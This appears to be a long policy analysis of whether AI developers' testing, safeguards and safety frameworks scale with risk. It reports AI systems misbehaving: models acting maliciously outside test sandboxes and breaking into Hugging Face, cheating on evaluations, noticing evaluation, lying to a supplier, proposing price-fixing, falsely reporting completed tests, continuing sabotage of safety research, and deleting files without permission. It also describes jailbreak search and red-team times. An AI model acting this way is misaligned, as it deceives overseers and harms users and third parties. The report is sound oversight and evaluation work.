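Automated question sets are the easiest tests to run. To check whether Astra could help with laboratory work on viruses, OpenAI gave it 322 questions written by virologists. Astra scored about 56%, against a threshold of 31%, which is roughly what a strong human expert gets. Recruiting 36 virologists to establish the human score was the slow part, but SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the questions, had to do this only once. Developers can then run the test on each new model as fast as their computers allow. OpenAI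 also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in a simulation, to see how often it would do something a user would strongly object to.

Developers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. One part of this work on Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip. That would take one chip almost 23 years, but ten thousand chips less than a day. For tests like these, the number of days before launch is almost no guide to the amount of work.

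Expert probing is harder to shorten because each discovery suggests what to try next, so doubling the number of experts doesn't halve the time. Experts who already know what they are looking for can still find a good deal quickly, as the UK institute did with Astra. After several models had attacked real software projects during tests, the institute built simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute did not get to a set of longer tests of how well Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

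Trials with human participants are slower still. To learn whether a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to give it to some beginners but not others, then wait while both groups do the work. More computing power can't shorten that wait, because the cells still take time to grow. For Astra, OpenAI relied on earlier trials and question sets. It treated the model as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, and noted that further trials might change this conclusion. Assuming the worst is a sensible substitute for a slow test, as long as the developer does so for every threshold. OpenAI did not do so for its "Critical" biology threshold. It concluded that Astra did not reach that threshold based on four prediction exercises, three of them new.

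Long agent tasks also take a minimum amount of time. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without their help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. A tester with three days could have run that sequence once, with 31 hours left. Running many copies at once helps testers count failures, but it doesn't help when the setup of each run depends on the result of the previous one. As models become able to work unsupervised for longer, a fixed number of days of testing therefore covers less of what they can do.

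### Testing one version and releasing another

A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and the final candidates of o3 and o4-mini, but METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they had released exactly the version that went through their final safety tests. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after those tests and had not mentioned them in the model's summary card.

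OpenAI's o3 shows that a released model can differ noticeably from the one the company first described, though such changes probably matter little in most cases. OpenAI had claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but an independent test of the public version found about 10%. OpenAI said the released model was "tuned for speed", according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025). The public seems to have got the weaker version, so a test for dangerous abilities on the earlier version would have overestimated those abilities in the released one, which is the safer error.

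Tests can also understate a model's abilities when users run it with better software than the testers had. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with specialised software and 62.7% with standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. METR may likewise have missed some of o3's abilities because it used simple scaffolds. Developers also release some products in settings they did not test separately. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for the "Pro" setting of GPT-5, which works on a problem several times in parallel, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting a strong guide. Models also change after launch, as GPT-4o did when an update led it to flatter users.

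Malicious users may train a model on dangerous material themselves. OpenAI had committed to testing for this by making such customised versions of its own models, but the Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, weaker ones. For the most serious biological dangers, OpenAI now tests a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which has not been trained to refuse requests. This is an improvement on testing a model that declines to answer, but it is not the test OpenAI promised, and the company acknowledges that further training could bring out abilities its tests missed.

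### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders cannot judge how much testing a model received unless the developer publishes a report, and in 2024 and 2025 several reports came late or not at all. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a report and published one in August 2025.

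A late report means customers are already using the model by the time independent researchers can spot a weak test, and the developer has less reason to fix it. It doesn't prove the developer skipped the tests.

The law has since made missing reports less likely. In January 2026, California began requiring large frontier developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and European rules require developers to evaluate their most powerful models. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day. The card is far more detailed than OpenAI's early ones and lists corrections made after publication, including revised scores on a set of health questions that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings. Reporting still has gaps. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the more powerful Pro version.

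### Testing before the developer's own staff use a model

A developer's employees may have been using a model for weeks before the public gets it. This early use matters little if the danger is a user who wants help with a weapon, because few employees want such help. It matters much more if the danger is an agent that breaks into systems or tampers with research, because the most valuable things such an agent could reach would be on the developer's internal network.

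OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing its latest model only after broad internal use had begun. Another company said its outside tests came before such use. A third company described formal rules for internal use that were less strict than those for public release. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate risks before broad internal use begins.

Within weeks OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, when its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. Even a perfect check just before the public launch would have come too late to prevent that. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, then limited access to some staff for a period. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules and began monitoring everything Astra did with tools, including during training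 and tests, using software that can alert a person to stop the work.

These changes are demanding, and they move testing to the point where it can do the most good. But OpenAI tightened its rules on internal testing only after the break-in, even though it had foreseen the danger in general terms. It had told the institute that internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model is highly capable of cyberattacks, and that it was speeding up its work on the problem. It was also already monitoring its internal coding agents.

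### More thorough, but harder to interpret

OpenAI now tests for more things than it did in 2023. It tracks 11 kinds of misaligned behaviour in its coding simulation, up from 6. It has also introduced harder tests to replace those on which its models scored near the maximum. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks in Astra before launch. Meta listed eight outside organisations that worked on its latest model, covering subjects from jailbreaks to biological weapons. Z.ai commissioned no outside tests, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations.

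In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its own framework and had outsiders test Gemini 3.1 Pro for it, so the industry did not agree that the danger was trivial.

Outside testers also get more access to each model than they used to. When METR evaluated o1-preview in 2024, it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. For GPT-5 in 2025, METR reviewed the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about its safety. The UK institute got an early version of o3's safeguards, and a year later, with GPT-5.5, it also saw how OpenAI's monitoring worked and the monitors' reasoning about requests. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant filters for its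 testers, and OpenAI gave some of its testers a version without refusal training.

The developers set the terms of this access. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before a launch. OpenAI also has the final say on what its system cards contain, as Google DeepMind does for its model cards. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the public should not regard the arrangement as formal oversight.

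Even METR's deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a reliable measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, with a range from 13 to 11,400 for the last estimate. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied on scores supplied by OpenAI and on the general trend to reach that conclusion.

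In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra remarked in 41% and 51% of samples that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. A longer testing period would have helped with only part of this problem. METR thinks that checking whether a model has merely learned to evade detection requires deep access to the developer's internal systems and cannot be done in a traditional pre-release test.

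At OpenAI, which has the best-documented record, testing has therefore become broader and more intensive since 2023, while the time for slow, independent probing has shrunk or at best stood still. The broader, more intensive testing supports the claim that safety effort scales with the stakes. The eight people's account of spring 2025 counts against it, as do the three days Apollo had with a far more dangerous model. However, OpenAI abandoned the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so launch dates are not always fixed. Models' capabilities have probably grown faster than testers' ability to draw confident conclusions about them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

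## Within one model, are the most dangerous uses better protected than everyday ones?

Staffing and testing records let us compare a developer with its own past, but more than the stakes has changed since 2023, including developers' income, their rivals, the law and the available methods. Comparing protections within a single model removes most of these differences, because the developer and the date are the same. If developers match their effort to the stakes, the model should be much harder to misuse for building a weapon than for ordinary mischief.

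The developers with the strongest safeguards protect against the most dangerous uses better than everyday ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the most direct measurement. The institute's experts posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. On the same model, they needed 10 minutes to find one for requests outside biology and 5 hours for biological misuse.

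That is a thirtyfold difference in expert time, but the difference in possible harm is probably larger. If the worst biological misuse could do a thousand times as much damage as the other requests, the logarithmic scaling figure is log 30 ÷ log 1,000, or about 0.49. This is only a rough indication, because attackers' time reflects the protection the developer achieved rather than the effort it put in.

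Some topics are easier to filter than others, and some expose the developer to more lawsuits, so the gap does not by itself show that developers chose to protect the most dangerous uses.

### What developers add for weapons and hacking

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its safety framework requires for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main addition was a pair of classifiers, separate AI models that check what the user asks and what Claude answers, and block the exchange if it falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. It also scanned for jailbreaks after conversations had taken place, paid outsiders to find them, and protected the model itself with more than 100 security controls, because someone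 who stole a copy could run it without the classifiers.

The protections were deliberately narrow and meant to stop someone from getting help with a whole chain of steps involving these weapons. Anthropic wrote that they did not aim to address unrelated problems, or even to stop a user from extracting a single commonly available fact about the weapons.

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing while its best model was still below the threshold, because it expected later models to come closer.

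The classifiers' extra computing and added refusals were moderate at first and then fell sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. If that generation needed about as much as the 2025 paper's system, the new overhead is less than 1% of the computing needed to run the model. Measured by computing power, safety effort would appear to have declined steeply, although the newer system was also more robust.

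Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a better test of how much a developer would give up for safety than protections that require so little sacrifice, because its safeguards made the product noticeably worse. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has additional classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In Fable 5's hacking safeguards, a simple detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most products, a blocked request goes to a weaker Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

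Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had known this would frustrate legitimate users, but chose it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. With the safeguards on, Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Most users noticed less, with no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

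In August Anthropic cut the number of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still passed on, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping this restriction, which counts as safety effort. But the broad filter also let it sell the model to everyone else while it worked on a more precise filter. The company said that waiting for the more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

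OpenAI has taken a similar approach. It rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, the model could develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws. After its models' scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% in three months, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would prepare as though each new model could reach the High level. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also uses software that monitors use and can block an answer or send the request to a less capable model.

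Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had testers attack its biology and hacking safeguards in particular, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biology questions. The offer covered only the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool. Two weeks later, OpenAI extended this protection beyond its flagship. It treated a model in its Instant series as High in both biology and cybersecurity for the first time, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI added safeguards to match.

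Filters work badly when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing. A security team and a criminal may both want to find the flaw in a company's software, and the text of the request often doesn't show which one is asking. Developers therefore also look at who the user is. OpenAI offers vetted defenders tiered access to stronger abilities through its Daybreak programme, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. OpenAI also handles requests more conservatively when they come from accounts it considers risky. Anthropic has verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists. Such programmes reduce how much legitimate work strict filters block, but they also create a group of users whom the filters no longer restrain.

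### How long the safeguards hold

The UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so its results show how much work an attack takes and not whether one is possible. It has published these times:

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
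| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, single questions | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, some multi-step tasks | About two more days |

Protection against biological misuse clearly improved over the period the institute measured, which the institute attributes to added layers of safeguards and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. The hacking figures are harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour result, but that the institute could not verify the final version. The institute warned that its times for Fable 5 do not measure how robust the model is relative to others, because the testing window was short and the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the institute was still trying to get it to complete long attacks reliably.

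Other testers also found Fable 5's hacking safeguards hard to defeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a public bounty in which people made about 100,000 attempts, over roughly 1,000 hours of work, to break very similar safeguards on another Claude model. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Participants could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier step after being blocked, so real attackers would have had an easier time. One paid firm took five days to adapt a method that let the model complete one serious task. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in the successor, Fable 5.1.

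### Everyday failures in the same models

Anthropic does not protect Fable 5 against ordinary harms in the same way:

| Harm | Main protection in Fable 5 at launch | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions | Severe loss of usefulness in biology |
| Hacking | Classifiers with a wide safety margin | An automated attacker completed 5% of test tasks |
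| Suicide and self-harm | Training, plus instructions in Anthropic's own app | 58% of long test conversations handled well without the instructions, 96% with them |
| False reports about its own work | Training | Cases persisted in internal use |

The percentages are not comparable because the hacking test involved an attacker trying to defeat the safeguards, while the self-harm conversations were graded on whether the model treated a person in distress well throughout.

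The self-harm result is still worrying. Without special instructions, two earlier Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, had scored 74% and 70%. The samples were small, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points for Fable 5, but Anthropic's experts also judged Fable 5 slightly weaker in these conversations. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and it sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope. Anthropic's weapons and hacking safeguards were becoming stronger at the same time.

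Mythos 5 also still invents facts. Anthropic lists cases from internal use in which the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not, and reported a security problem based on a test it had not run. An outside comparison found Mythos 5 about level with other recent Claude models on most measures of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, and better than its competitors. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that the degree of sycophancy depends on how users phrase their messages.

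OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult real-world requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, and that it applied limits for users under 18 more consistently. Models now rarely give harmful answers to single questions about suicide, and Fable 5 gives a harmless answer more than 99% of the time. Developers address everyday harms with training, tests and written instructions, but not with a separate system that stops the conversation when it detects danger.

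### Priority, ease or legal pressure?

Part of the gap exists because requests about weapons are easier to filter. The UK institute notes that a topic with few innocent uses is easier to defend without hurting legitimate users. Very few people need detailed help with a nerve agent, for example, so a developer can block the subject with little inconvenience to users. Flattery can occur in any conversation, so blocking particular subjects doesn't prevent it. A classifier can recognise a conversation about suicide, but ending the conversation may be the worst response, because the person needs a good answer.

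Ease of filtering cannot explain how Anthropic handled hacking, however. Hacking is hard to filter, yet Anthropic blocked much of it in Fable 5. It also protected Fable 5 far more heavily than Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model on sale at the same time. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5. Hacking was equally hard to filter in both models, and the main difference was in what they could do without safeguards. Mythos 5 produced a working attack on a part of the Firefox browser in 88% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 9%.

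Anthropic could have given Opus 4.8 nearly the same safeguards, as it did for the public bounty. It chose to leave Opus 4.8, the weaker model, with fewer restrictions and recommended it to security professionals. This is strong evidence that stakes influence effort, because the developer, date and subject were all the same. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking.

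If past lawsuits decided where developers put their strongest safeguards, self-harm would be near the top of the list. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and the Future of Life Institute describes a growing wave of such claims. But a weapon attack traced to a chatbot might cost its developer more than all these cases together, so fear of future liability could lead developers to the same priorities as concern for the public.

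Regulation does not explain the timing well either. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, months before California's reporting rules took effect. In 2026 it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its compliance framework's two risk tiers for hacking, but still decided that the model's abilities required extra safeguards before a general release.

Private stakes may also matter. The instructions that raised Fable 5's score on self-harm from 58% to 96% apply in Anthropic's own app, but Anthropic only encourages other companies that build products on the model to write their own. For biological weapons, the classifiers stay on for those companies too, unless Anthropic exempts a user. There is a practical reason to let companies write their own instructions, since a medical service may need different ones from a coding tool. But the better-protected product is also the one that carries Anthropic's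 name.

Fable 5 also has classifiers against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers, and against helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic justifies the second kind by the danger of speeding up AI development in general. Both kinds also protect its business. Anthropic says its hacking classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malicious software, although it has separate classifiers for some of the subjects those classifiers leave out. So the subjects with their own classifiers are not simply the ones that could harm the public most.

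### Developers with thinner safeguards

The pattern is much weaker elsewhere. The UK institute compared two recent frontier models from different companies on biological misuse alone. One took about ten times as long to jailbreak as the other, which took only 30 minutes. The institute says such differences usually come from how much effort a company puts into its defences and which models it chooses to defend. In one large competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

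The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that some developers put everyday harms ahead of the most severe ones. Its reviewers gave the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C- for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks and privacy among other things, but an F for assessing severe risks. They attributed the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety, so legal pressure may explain more of their safety practices than it does of Anthropic's. xAI did poorly in both categories, with an F for current harms and a D- for risk assessment. The reviewers graded different practices in each category, so a small difference means little, but the gap between C- and F is hard to reconcile with a general rule that developers put the gravest dangers first.

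Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy. Users can then switch off any attached classifier and cheaply train away the refusals. The UK institute needed 20 minutes to jailbreak one such model, compared with 5 hours for a well-defended closed one. Removing dangerous material from the data before training may work better. In October 2026 the institute found this effective for models that work with proteins, though further training might restore what the developer had removed.

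These models also limit what the careful developers can achieve. The institute found that two recent Chinese models with public weights were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but criminals may only have to wait until a similarly capable model is released without such safeguards.

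### When the model itself misbehaves

The classifiers are designed to stop dangerous people from misusing a model that does what they ask. They do much less to stop a model from doing something harmful while carrying out an innocent request, because the subject of the conversation may not look suspicious.

In a test by the company Andon Labs, Fable 5 ran a simulated vending machine business against other AI models, with the warning that only the most profitable would keep operating. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, which it had described as unethical and illegal, and it lied to a supplier about a competing offer. The safeguards never handed the conversation over to a weaker model, presumably because it was about selling snacks rather than a dangerous subject.

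Anthropic's own tests showed a similar weakness in coding. Anthropic took past sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had newer models continue from just before the destructive act. Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to affect more people, for instance by changing shared databases. The UK institute gave both models records of work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, though it never started sabotage in the institute's other tests.

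A filter for hacking might catch some misbehaviour of this kind. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build attacks on a browser component, so they could plausibly also detect a model hacking on its own initiative. But they took an average of 27 steps to flag an attempt, and the partners who use Mythos 5 do not have these classifiers. During one of the UK institute's routine hacking tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other programs depend on).

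Developers rely mainly on training and monitoring to guard against a model's own misconduct. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced for Astra after the Hugging Face break-in is the nearest equivalent to a weapons classifier, because it checks what the model does as well as what the user asks for. Anthropic considers the risk of serious harm from its models' misconduct very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview. If that is right, lighter protection than for biological weapons may be reasonable given the present stakes.

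The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were less satisfied. Their best grade for existential safety, which includes keeping control of much more powerful AI, was a D+, compared with a C+ for risk assessment and a B- for current harms. Part of the difference must come from the difficulty of the problem, since nobody has invented a reliable safeguard yet.

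## Have developers kept their written promises to raise protection as danger grows?

Anthropic put weapons classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a policy it first published in September 2023, when its models were little more than chat interfaces. A safety framework like this one turns the scaling claim into a rule that if a model can do X, the developer must have protection Y in place.

Under such a rule, effort rises in steps. A developer can add no protection while its models improve below a threshold, but must add a lot at once when a model reaches it. The promise's value depends on where the developer sets the threshold, who decides that a model has reached it, and whether the threshold is still in place at that point.

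### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025, covers only "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that it set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", which is very nearly the scaling claim itself. It tracks three abilities, each with two thresholds:

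| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological weapon without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
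| Self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The table is slightly simplified. OpenAI also counts a superhuman research agent as Critical for self-improvement, and new strategies for attacking well-defended targets as Critical for hacking.

A High model needs strong security during development. If it is rated High for weapons or hacking, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it.

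Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with pass marks that they chose in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower testing, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model.

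OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI end the leadership's power to overrule the group, because the person responsible for revenue also makes the final safety decisions.

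For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not written that standard. OpenAI would therefore set its own conditions for ending a halt, possibly during the halt. The rule first applied in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

### Parallel rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

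Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one known weapons and the other new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the fourth covers AI that dramatically speeds up research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it promises only to carry out its own plans.

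Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The Future of Life Institute says DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company, but the institute could not determine which internal body, if any, can stop a release that executives want.

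### What the developers changed

OpenAI's 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked dangers, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for an ability if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

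OpenAI argues that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. But the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is a better constraint, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often and has logged each change:

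| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its ASL-3 security must stop | Misuse was likelier through a jailbreak than through theft |
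| February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause | Ambiguous tests, politics and rivals |
| April 2026 | Clarified that the research threshold means doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| July 2026 | Ruled out meeting the research threshold when progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is contributing a lot | A steady trend need not accelerate |

Most of these reasons are sensible individually. The October 2024 change followed a review in which Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. The three-day delay put nobody in danger, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself. But Anthropic responded to the missed deadline partly by moving it, and narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard.

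The February 2026 change was much more significant. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 3.0 removed this requirement. It also turned the security level meant to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model into a recommendation for the industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

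Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its models had come close to thresholds, but no one could show that they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed the quick tests, and by the time a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, stronger models had replaced the ones it tested. Second, governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest protections alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

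Anthropic put more weight on competition when it spoke to the press. Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

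The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached a danger threshold. It also found that some of the four now made their restraint conditional on what competitors did. But Google DeepMind and Meta also expanded their frameworks. Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks and added provisions on losing control of a model.

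### Does a lone pause help anyone?

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and its influence over policy.

Whether this is right depends on the danger. If a criminal wants help with a weapon and two companies' models can provide it, one company's safeguards achieve little, because the criminal can go to the other. A lone pause can do more to reduce the risk of losing control of a model. If three developers each run an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%. If one of them pauses, the chance falls to about 2%, even if the other two do nothing to become safer. A lone pause therefore reduces the total risk unless it makes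 the rivals faster or more reckless, or the pausing company would have used its position to make them safer.

Anthropic believes it would have done so, which is plausible, since other companies copied both its policy and its classifiers. But every developer can make this argument about itself. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify.

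Other critics object more to the timing of the reasoning than to the reasoning itself. They argue that Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and that a pledge that lapses when rivals compete was weak from the start. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a widely read commentary on the change, Zvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any developer worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

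Anthropic replies that it already expected in 2023 to need help at the higher levels, and hoped that governments would see the danger and coordinate by the time those levels were reached. By this account, it could keep its promise only if its forecast came true, which it did not. That is more forgivable than bad faith, but it leaves anyone who relied on the promise no better protected.

Some conditional promises remain. They apply once Anthropic has, or in the first case is about to have, a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

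| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Delay as needed until it matches them |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | No promised delay |

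The third row follows from the other two. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances as well, but it does not promise to. Models of AI races predict the deepest cuts to safety in a close race with a careless rival, which is also a fair description of the industry in 2026.

### Nine companies graded

The broadest comparison of these policies is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks:

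| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
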